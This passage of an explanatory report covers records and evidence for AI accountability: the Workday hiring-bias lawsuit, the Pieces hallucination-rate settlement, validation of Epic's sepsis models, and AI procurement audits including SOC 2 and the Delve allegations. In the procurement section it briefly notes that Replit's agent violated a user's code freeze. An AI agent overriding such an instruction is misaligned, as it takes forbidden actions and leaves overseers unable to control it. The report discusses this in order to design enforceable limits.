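Rejected applicants can also try to get records by suing. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplies recruitment and personnel management software, in a federal court in California. He alleges that its system for recommending applicants discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Four other people over 40 have joined the suit. They say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and almost never got an interview.

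Local Law 144 would have been of little use to the plaintiffs suing Workday, because it places no duty on suppliers and its audits don't cover age or disability. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead as a nationwide collective action, which other people can choose to join. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the ruling let Mobley notify people in a similar position, and Workday could present its own evidence later. Those people had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs.

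Much of the argument has been about disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a group, even unintentionally. Workday argued that the federal law on age discrimination doesn't let job applicants bring such claims, and HR Dive, a trade publication, notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. The judge disagreed. In June 2026 she also let claims under California law continue, though Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (2026) reports that Workday won part of its motion to dismiss. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported on 6 July that she had refused to let Workday immediately appeal the ruling on age claims. These rulings don't decide whether the software discriminated.

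The court needs records of individual applications to decide that. Hundreds of rejections don't show that software caused them, since an employer may not have switched on the recommendation feature, or a recruiter may have rejected someone the software recommended. In the last of three stages in one plan in the court file, the two sides would ask Workday's customers for the "recommendation" status of everyone who joined the case. Applicants would have to accept that the employers they applied to would learn their names.

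The kind of log that Ojewale and colleagues propose would make this much easier. For each application, it would record the tool's version, its recommendation, and the recruiter's decision. The plaintiffs could match these entries with applicants' ages and compare how often the tool recommended people over and under 40. Without them, the plaintiffs may have only the employer's final decision, which mixes the software's effect with the recruiter's.

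Applicants who sue can obtain records that an employer would never publish, but lawsuits are slow. More than three years after Mobley sued, the main question is still open. The federal government is also less likely to help. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley earlier, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered it to stop using disparate impact in enforcement. The order weakens one of the main reasons for employers to worry about a ratio below 0.8, although applicants can still sue.

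### California's four-year rule

California rules that took effect on 1 October 2025 require employers to keep employment records, including automated-decision data, for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). A case like Mobley's depends on this kind of data. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for keeping logs.

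California's rules are much wider than New York City's definition, covering systems that "facilitate human decision-making" in recruitment, hiring and promotion (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2025). If the accountancy firm were in California, it couldn't avoid the rules by cutting the ranking's weight from 40% to 30%. The rules also confirm that a test or puzzle game that reveals a disability may be an unlawful medical inquiry. Impact ratios for sex or race would not detect this harm.

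California does not require a published audit, so applicants learn less at the time. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) covers two other states whose laws also lack this requirement. Illinois has banned AI with discriminatory effects in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to notify staff, but it has postponed the detailed rules. Connecticut will require notices from October 2027, and its courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. Careful testing could therefore help a Connecticut employer, while an employer in New York City may see a published audit mainly as a legal risk.

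Keeping data for four years doesn't ensure that anyone examines it. An employer in California could store every score and never compare men's with women's until a rejected applicant sues. If the scores are on the supplier's servers, the employer also needs a contract that stops the supplier from deleting them too soon.

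## Hospitals and the accuracy figures of their AI suppliers

New York City tells auditors how to calculate an impact ratio, so readers can at least compare the ratios in different audits. But a hospital that buys AI usually gets an accuracy figure that the supplier has defined, measured and chosen to publish. In September 2024, one such figure led to a settlement in Texas.

### "Less than 0.001%"

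Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that uses generative AI to summarise patients' records. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same rate. A hallucination is a statement that a language model made up, such as an allergy the patient doesn't have. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used the product, and the company had said it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries.

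Texas attorney general Ken Paxton alleged that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the hospitals. The two sides settled with an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise to the state. It requires Pieces to define any accuracy metric it advertises and explain how it calculated the result. Pieces must also tell customers about harmful uses of its products that it knows or could reasonably know of. Legal Newsline adds that hospital staff must learn how far to rely on the software. The agreement includes no financial penalty and lasts five years, though the attorney general can end it after one year if Pieces asks.

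Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement. The settlement didn't decide who was right. Its most useful term for a hospital is the requirement that Pieces define its accuracy figures and explain how it calculated them, because nobody can check a hallucination rate of "below 1 in 100,000" without that information.

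### How many summaries someone has to check

Suppose a share p of all summaries contain a critical error, and clinicians who don't work for the supplier check n summaries chosen at random. The chance that they find no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is under 5%, they can rule out an error rate of p with 95% confidence. The borderline case is:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

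p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A supplier whose checkers find no error in 1,000 summaries can therefore claim an error rate below 0.3%, or about 1 in 333. To claim a rate below 1 in 100,000, it needs about 300,000 checked summaries with no critical errors. If the checkers find one, the supplier needs about 474,000 in total to support the same claim.

At five minutes per summary, 300,000 checks would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve people working full-time for a year. Pieces had plenty of summaries, but checking them is expensive. A supplier could use software instead, but people would still have to find out how many errors the software misses. If the checkers, whether people or software, miss half of the critical errors, the supplier needs 600,000 clean results instead of 300,000.

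A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence, because doctors use a summary to avoid reading the whole record and so will often not notice that it is wrong. The checks also have to be independent of each other. If the software summarises the same patient's record every day for a month and copies its own earlier text, checking all 30 summaries may provide little more evidence than checking one.

Few hospitals need an error rate as low as 0.001% (1 in 100,000). If a doctor compares each draft with the record before anyone acts on it, a hospital might accept 1 in 1,000, and 3,000 checks that found no errors would support that rate. A supplier that advertised 1 in 1,000 and included those checks would give its customers more useful information than one that advertised 0.001% without explanation.

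### What counts as an error, and in which patients

The answer also depends on what the checkers count. In this invented example, they have read 10,000 summaries from one product:

| What counts as an error | Summaries with an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong statement or important omission | 500 | 5% |
| A made-up statement | 80 | 0.8% |
| A made-up statement that could seriously harm the patient | 6 | 0.06% |
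| The same, after the supplier's staff have corrected what they noticed | 1 | 0.01% |

All four rates are correct, though the highest is 500 times the lowest. A missing allergy can be as dangerous as an invented one, but it isn't usually called a hallucination, so a supplier can leave it out of its hallucination rate without lying.

It also matters whether the error rate is per statement or per summary. If a summary contains 30 statements, one error per 100,000 statements is about one per 3,300 summaries. That would mean about 1,600 errors in 5.4 million summaries, compared with 54 if the rate applied to whole summaries.

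The error rate also depends on which patients are in the test. Suppose the software makes a critical error in 0.1% of summaries for short, simple stays and in 2% for long, complicated ones. If 5% of the test cases are long stays, the overall rate is about 0.2%. A cancer hospital where 40% of patients have long stays would see a rate of 0.86% with the same software, more than four times as high. Adding more test cases with the same mix of patients would not reveal this.

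### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes the record software that more than half of US hospitals use, released a model for predicting sepsis. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can shut down a patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes, and each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert to staff.

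Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a random patient who doesn't. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

Hundreds of hospitals were using the model when researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own patients. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They found an AUC of 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or higher, which is within the range Epic recommended, the results were:

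| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of those alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had already recognised sepsis in many of the 843 patients whom the model correctly flagged. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time, so the model raised 38 alerts for each patient whom an alert might have helped.

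Much of the gap between the two AUCs comes from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says that Epic had identified cases from hospital bills and dated the onset to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic had therefore trained the model to predict what clinicians were about to notice anyway. The Michigan team used criteria closer to the government's and excluded scores from after a clinician had stepped in. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients. Epic's customers therefore got a misleading figure even though it was based on 405,000 encounters, more than enough to support a claim of 1 in 100,000 if the measure had been right.

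Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and had skipped the tuning a hospital does before using the model. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The point about tuning is fair, but the point about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more than the 67% of cases missed in the study, and it would not have changed the AUC.

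The model's accuracy depended on the hospital as well as the definition. In a later study, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, where a good warning would be most valuable. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites a handful of outside tests of the first version, in which the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

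### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022 that addressed criticisms of the old one, which had used antibiotics as a predictor even though doctors who order them often already suspect an infection. Hospitals can also adjust the new model to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems that had all made this adjustment.

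The new model beat the old one at every site. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, while the old model's on the same patients was between 0.65 and 0.84. Epic's own figure for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, held up well this time. But the hospitals differed a lot:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
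| Share of flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37 instead of working out its own, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer.

The choice of patients also affects the result in the last row. The model can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and left out patients who already had sepsis by then and had no blood count. At Michigan that was 30 of every 100 sepsis patients. Catching 60% of the other 70 means catching 42 of all 100. The exclusion is defensible, since nobody can predict sepsis that has already begun, but a hospital that takes "60%" to mean 60 of every 100 sepsis patients would overestimate how many the model catches.

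The figures also depend on whether one counts patients or individual scores. Between 13% and 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis, but only 2% to 4% of high scores came within four hours before sepsis began. Staff would face 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours, unless the hospital silenced repeat alerts.

Wong and colleagues didn't measure whether the model saves lives, and they can't say how it performs at a hospital that skips the adjustment. Their paper also reports that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the unfavourable Michigan study.

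### Do hospitals test what they buy?

Many hospitals don't test their suppliers' AI models on their own patients. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce such tools without validating them, and cite a 2025 study by Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs*. That study used a 2023 national survey in which 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and most of those hospitals had models from the supplier of their record software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. The hospitals reported this themselves, and one that had compared only a few dozen scores with patients' records could have answered yes. The survey is also too old to be much evidence about software that writes summaries.

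Bank supervisors expect people who didn't build a model to validate it. A hospital can do something similar by running a new model silently for a few months. The software calculates scores but shows them to nobody, and the hospital later compares them with which patients developed sepsis, using a definition it chose beforehand. The best time to do this is before staff depend on the model. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently, but the hospitals in their study needed working alerts.

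Smaller hospitals have trouble collecting enough cases to measure a model's accuracy precisely. At MetroHealth, 2.2% of encounters involved sepsis, so a hospital with a similar rate needs about 4,500 encounters to collect 100 cases. If the model catches 60 of those, the true share of sepsis cases it catches could still be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Small hospitals could pool their results, as the four health systems did without sharing any patient data, but each hospital would still need to look at its own figures.

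A hospital can also record what staff do with the AI's output. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, is testing AI in six states to screen requests for treatment. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a health care blog, reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after people reviewed the rest. Reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. These aren't necessarily mistakes by the AI, because a cautious system might pass every doubtful request to a person, but nobody could investigate whether they were without a record of both decisions.

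### The federal label for predictive tools

From the start of 2025, a federal rule required developers of certified record software in the US to show users 31 "source attributes", often called a model card, for any predictive tool that came with it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies the software, and more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. The attributes included who had developed and paid for the tool, its intended use and the uses it wasn't meant for, the data behind it, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain it. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the description had to be in plain language and available through the software. Developers also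 had to manage the tools' risks.

In December 2025 the health department proposed to drop both duties. ONC kept this part of the plan despite many objections, but it cut back other parts, so the final rule removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34. According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026. By the end of 2026, then, federal certification will no longer require a model card.

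ONC mainly argues that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC had already cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness in the proposal. It also argues that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. The department expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, so this figure doesn't show what the cards cost. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the final rule, predicts that lower barriers will increase competition and give hospitals more choice.

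Nonalgorithmic reports that most people who commented on the model cards wanted to keep them. Some pointed out that the cards' real readers are the staff who buy software and oversee its safety. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition label. Many predictive tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so their only remaining federal protection is the rule against discrimination. That rule doesn't help a hospital whose sepsis model misses two-thirds of cases in every patient group.

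The critics have the better argument about readers. A purchasing committee might open a card once, before the hospital spends millions of dollars, and a count of how often doctors click on it during a night shift would miss that. But the developer wrote the card, a weakness that neither side's main argument addresses. Epic's sepsis model already had an information sheet, and the AUC on it didn't hold up in Michigan. An attentive reader could have learned more from a description of the data, since anyone who knows how hospitals bill would be wary of "sepsis according to hospital bills". The rule made such descriptions routine, but it didn't require anyone outside the company to check the numbers.

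Developers may keep publishing the cards voluntarily, and hospitals can demand the same information when they buy software. A large health system with its own data scientists will know what to ask for and can check the answers. A rural hospital with one IT manager probably can't do either, and it loses the most when the information no longer comes with the product.

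## Customer questionnaires, contracts and certificates

A rural hospital may have to accept whatever documents its supplier offers, but a large company can refuse to buy until it gets better ones. For example, a small software firm in Denver might want to sell an AI agent, built on another developer's base model, to a chain of 600 home-goods stores. The agent answers shoppers' questions and can issue refunds of up to $200. A mistaken refund would cost the retailer a little money, but someone could die if the agent told a shopper that a recalled heater was safe to use.

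### The questionnaire

The retailer's security department starts with a long list of questions, which it can borrow from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes lists of security controls. Version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix has 247 control objectives, and the matching questionnaire has 320 questions (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Thirteen controls concern the security of the model itself, including whether someone could steal the model, corrupt its training data, or hide hostile instructions in an ordinary message to it.

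Suppliers can assess themselves with Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). It extends an older questionnaire for cloud services, which Cloud Security Alliance's *CCM and CAIQ FAQ* (2023) describes as a set of yes/no questions. A supplier can write "yes" quickly, but the answer is hard to check. Software can also draft the answers. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, a defence of the compliance start-up Delve, Kaushik notes that even the company's anonymous critic acknowledged that its AI had automated 70% of a security questionnaire. At that rate, software would draft answers to 224 of the AI-CAIQ's 320 questions, and the customer couldn't tell which of those answers anyone at the supplier had read.

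More useful questions appear in Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026). They are for auditors of companies that buy AI, so the retailer may have to answer them itself and will need its supplier's help. One is "Is there a process for reviewing changes from vendors (e.g., model version updates)?" A good answer would be that the Denver firm gives 30 days' notice before it changes the base model, runs the same 400 test conversations on the old and new versions, and sends both sets of results to a named person at the retailer, who approves or refuses the change. "We read the release notes" is a poor answer, because the base model's developer wrote them without knowing about the heater.

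Another question is "Are vendors required to demonstrate issue resolution with supporting evidence?" Suppose the agent has refunded an order that the shopper never paid for. A ticket marked "closed" doesn't show that the problem was fixed. The supplier should send the original conversation, a description of what it changed, and the results of 200 similar conversations before and after the change. The retailer can then test the agent with some conversations of its own.

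The guidelines also tell auditors to check whether the buyer requires its suppliers to document what their agents can do and what controls apply. A good document would list every action the agent can take, its limit, and the software that enforces the limit. A payment system that rejects anything above $200 enforces that limit whatever the model writes. If the limit appears only in the agent's instructions, the model may exceed it, just as Replit's agent violated Jason Lemkin's code freeze.

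Some large buyers publish their own rules. Microsoft's Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance programme requires suppliers that handle its personal or confidential data to confirm every year that they meet its data protection requirements, which include a section on AI systems. For riskier work, where a false answer would do more damage, Microsoft also asks for confirmation from an independent assessor.

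### Test results and logs

Most of these questions are about security. The retailer uses an AI annex, a supplement to the contract that covers the system's behaviour, to ask about the heater. The supplier replies that the agent answered 98% of 5,000 test conversations correctly. The 100 wrong answers could include 88 about opening hours and 12 about recalls. If only 40 of the conversations were about recalls, the agent's accuracy on recalls would then be 70%.

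The retailer should therefore ask for results by type of question and also run its own tests. It could write 300 questions about past recalls, with the misspellings and vague descriptions that shoppers use ("the white heater from last winter"). If the agent makes no dangerous errors in 300 conversations that resemble real ones, the retailer can be 95% confident that the rate of such errors is below about 1%. It should keep the questions secret, since a supplier that has seen them could adjust the agent to pass.

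Suppliers have fair reasons to refuse some requests. The Denver firm's test conversations may include other customers' data, and a firm with 20 employees can't run a different set of tests for each of 50 buyers. A trial account solves much of this, because the retailer runs the tests itself and the supplier doesn't have to hand over anything confidential.

The retailer also needs the logs of its own shoppers' conversations, including which version of the agent was running and every refund the agent tried to make. The Alliance's guidelines tell auditors to check that customers collect and review logs of how they use a provider's AI. A retailer that keeps its own copy can compare it with the supplier's if the two companies later disagree, and still has the logs if the supplier goes bankrupt.

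### Audit rights and incident notice

The retailer's first draft of the contract lets it inspect any records and systems connected with the agent. The supplier's lawyers may reply by limiting inspections to one a year, with 30 days' notice and at the retailer's expense, and by letting the supplier satisfy any request with its latest auditor's report. That last condition would reduce the right to inspect to a right to read a report, so the retailer should at least keep the right to inspect after a serious incident. A right to request particular records and receive them within ten working days is probably more useful in practice than an inspection visit to Denver, which few retailers would ever make.

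Incident clauses often come from older security contracts, where an incident means unauthorised access to data. Under such a clause, the supplier wouldn't have to report that the agent gave dangerous advice about a heater, because this involves no unauthorised access. The contract needs a definition that includes dangerous advice and unauthorised payments, and a deadline that starts when the supplier first learns of the problem. If the deadline starts when the supplier "confirms" an incident, a slow investigation can delay the notice for weeks.

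Another of the supplier's customers may discover a problem. Suppose a chain of garden centres finds that the agent gives refunds to anyone who claims to be a store manager. The retailer's agent probably has the same weakness, but a clause about incidents "affecting the customer" might not cover it until someone exploits it there. The supplier can describe the weakness without naming the garden centres. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) similarly advises customers to share findings that may affect others while respecting confidentiality.

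The auditing guidelines also include the question "Are liability terms clear?" Even if they are, a contract that limits damages to a year's fees of $240,000 would let the retailer recover very little of what a fatal fire could cost it. The right to switch the agent off immediately and end the contract without a penalty is easier to use, and it gives the supplier a reason to respond when the retailer reports a problem.

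### The US government as a customer

The US government buys enough software to insist on terms that a retailer might not get. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI. The Office told agencies to write contracts that let them monitor a system's performance and risks over time and require suppliers to give notice before adding new AI features. Suppliers also needed an agency's explicit consent to train commercial models on its non-public data. The Office also told agencies to avoid depending on a single supplier. This matters for audit trails because an agency that can't switch suppliers has little power to demand better records.

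Memorandum M-26-04 followed in December 2025. It carries out President Trump's order against what he calls "woke AI" and makes compliance with the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality a condition of contracts for language models. At a minimum, agencies were to obtain the supplier's acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report bad outputs, and a model, system or data card. They could also request information such as evaluation results, but were to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights.

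A supplier could provide all four basic items without saying how often its model gives veterans wrong answers about their benefits. The card usually describes a general model, while the agency needs test results for its particular use. The monitoring terms in the April memorandum are better suited to producing those results, if agencies have staff who can run the tests.

### What auditors look at

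The Denver firm would like to send a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead of answering every question. The two cover different things, though many buyers treat them as interchangeable.

| | SOC 2 Type II report | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | Controls over a named service, such as who can change its software | How the company manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments |
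| Who does the work | A licensed accounting firm | A certification body |
| Who usually chooses and pays the auditor | The supplier | The supplier |
| Time covered | A past period, often 6 to 12 months | Valid for three years, with yearly visits |
| What the customer receives | A description of the service, the tests, any failures and the auditor's opinion | A short certificate that states its scope |

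A SOC 2 report is an attestation. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* explains that only a licensed accounting firm can carry out the examination. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period. Every report covers security, and the supplier decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or correct data processing.

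Suppose the Denver firm's rule is that a manager must approve every change to the agent. It made 1,000 changes during the year, and 40 of them had no approval. The auditor picks 25 changes at random and checks each one. The chance that all 25 have an approval is roughly:

0.96²⁵ ≈ 0.36

So about one time in three, an honest auditor would find nothing wrong. Sampling is a sensible way to catch controls that fail often, but it often misses those that fail occasionally. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes more generally that a Type II report covers selected controls for a limited period and doesn't guarantee security.

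Even if all 1,000 changes had an approval, the auditor wouldn't know whether the agent recognises recalled heaters. The auditor checks that someone ran the firm's tests before each release, and those tests might not include any recalls.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires a company to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people. But the company sets its own objectives and decides what risk it will accept, and the auditor checks that it followed a proper process. Two suppliers could therefore hold the same certificate even if one tolerates one dangerous answer in 100 and the other tolerates one in 100,000. The written risk assessment behind the certificate would be much more informative for a buyer, who has to ask for it separately.

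Buyers also need to check what a report or certificate covers. A report for January to June doesn't cover an agent that the supplier launched in September, and a certificate for the Denver office may leave out the contractors who label its data. The supplier's SOC 2 report usually excludes the base model's developer, so the audit doesn't cover what happens to the shopper's question after it leaves the supplier's servers. In its implementation guidelines, the Alliance tells customers to read a provider's audit report for gaps that matter to their use, and to track whether the provider fixes the critical findings.

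### The allegations against Delve

A start-up can lose a sale if it doesn't have a SOC 2 report, as Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* describes, so it has good reason to want one fast. Delve sold software that it promised would speed up the work. Two students left MIT in 2023 to build the company, which quickly reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

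In March 2026, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) accused the company Delve of producing fake evidence, writing auditors' conclusions for firms that then rubber-stamped them, and skipping major requirements while telling customers they were fully compliant. DeepDelver is the pseudonym of a former Delve customer, according to The Tech. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, and Inc. names three customers that said they were moving to rival platforms.

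Delve denies the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that Delve never issues reports, that independent licensed auditors test the controls and write the opinions, and that reports look alike because everyone works from the same standards. It also says the ready-made board minutes DeepDelver complained about were templates for customers to edit. In their later statement, Kaushik and co-founder Selin Kocalar blamed a cyberattack by someone who had bought the product under false pretences and copied internal data. They also apologised to customers for the inconvenience and admitted that the company "fell short" of its own standards as it grew. They offered free repeat audits, removed some audit firms from their network and halted all automation that touched the audit process.

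The press has not confirmed these allegations. Inc., The Tech and IANS all attribute them to the anonymous author, and Oliver, who had not verified them, thought them specific enough to take seriously. Delve's own statements support some conclusions, though they don't prove that anyone invented evidence. The founders say the post included a spreadsheet that the attacker took from them, so at least some of the material came from inside Delve, even if DeepDelver took it out of context. Delve also removed audit firms that didn't meet its standards, and so conceded that it had been sending customers to such firms.

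Whether identical text in two companies' audit reports is a problem depends on which part is identical. Two companies can reasonably describe a password rule in the same words, but they can't both have had an auditor check 25 new employees' training records if one of them hired only six people that year. A template for meeting minutes is also harmless unless someone saves it unchanged as the record of a meeting that never took place. The record is then false, and checking its hash or signature would not reveal this.

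The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), whose standards govern SOC 2 work, addressed the general problem in May without naming Delve. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, some accounting firms rely too heavily on outside compliance platforms. A firm's work does not meet professional standards if its reports have identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests because it ignored differences between clients.

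AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) explains that other accountants check the work of accounting firms in the AICPA's programme once every three years. According to the new advice, reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. When reviewers see warning signs, such as an implausibly short timetable, they may now select about five files from different partners and compare them. Comparison can reveal copied reports that look fine on their own. Large buyers could also compare the hundreds of reports they have on file.

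If the allegations against Delve are true, professional readers of Delve-linked reports seem to have missed the problem. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, some large technology companies appear to have accepted these reports when they reviewed suppliers, and at least one public company reportedly cited one in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Delve reportedly handled certification work for LiteLLM, whose software connects companies to several AI models. According to TechInformed, LiteLLM had advertised a SOC 2 Type II report and certification under ISO 27001, an information security standard. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia then announced that the company would be recertified through a rival platform and look for independent auditors. LiteLLM later announced the new report in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. Hackers also exploited LiteLLM's software,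 and HR Dive cites a report that this affected "thousands" of companies, including the AI training company Mercor. Companies with genuine reports also get hacked, so the attack doesn't show that the old certificates were to blame.

Scape, another Delve customer, argued in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls were in place and that the question was whether Delve had properly verified them. That may well be right, but Scape's customers wanted a SOC 2 report so that they wouldn't have to take Scape's word for it.

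### A certificate for the wrong silicone

A much better documented failure comes from medical devices. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse made breast implants from cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical grade. The German certification body TÜV Rheinland had assessed the company's quality system, which allowed the company to put the CE marking on the implants. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited the manufacturer eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never examined the business records or had the implants tested. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, and a court later sent the company's founder to prison.

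The Court of Justice ruled that the law then in force did not generally require a certification body to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, unless it had evidence that something might be wrong. Auditors could therefore follow the usual procedure without ever examining an implant. Purchase records would have shown what silicone the company was buying, and a laboratory could have tested an implant that was on sale. The equivalent check for an AI agent is to question the version that customers use, without telling the supplier when.

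### Do certified companies get better results?

Researchers have had time to study older certificates. David Levine and Michael Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010) compared Californian companies that had adopted ISO 9001, a quality management standard, with similar ones that hadn't, nearly 1,000 in all. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and their sales, employment and pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

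ISO/IEC 42001 works much like ISO 9001, so this study gives some reason to expect that a certified AI supplier will be better organised and still in business in five years. That should matter to a retailer, but the study is weak evidence about whether the supplier's AI will give dangerous advice. ISO 9001 wasn't designed to improve workplace safety, and the study found little change in safety. Even with careful matching, the study can't rule out that well-run companies are simply more likely to seek certificates.

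Jodi Short and Michael Toffel came closer to the question of safety in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They studied US industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to monitoring their own compliance. Sites were more likely to keep this commitment if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if the sites had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with a poor compliance record were less likely to keep it.

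For AI, this suggests that a supplier's promises are more reliable in an industry with active inspectors. A firm that sells to banks knows that an examiner may ask its customers about the product, while one that sold hiring software in New York City had little to fear from the DCWP during the years the Comptroller examined. The finding about poor records is unwelcome for buyers, who most want certificates to reassure them about suppliers that have already had problems.

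How auditors are chosen and paid can also affect what they report. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Industrial plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported figures just below the legal limit when the real ones were above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so the result can't be credited to the payment alone.

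AI suppliers also choose and pay their auditors, but buyers could do this instead. Fifty customers of the Denver firm could each pay $2,000 into a fund and jointly choose someone to test the agent. They would still have to agree on what to measure, which is harder than it was in Gujarat, where auditors could put an instrument in a chimney. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined audit reports on 19 large online platforms and search engines under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires such companies to pay for independent audits. It found significant difficulties in verifying the platforms' disclosures about their own practices. AI auditors will probably have the same trouble with any claim they can't test directly.

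### Renewal

After a year, the retailer has logs of 400,000 conversations with its own shoppers, along with complaints and refund records. No auditor had this evidence before the sale. The retailer's staff can read every conversation about a recall and a random sample of the rest.

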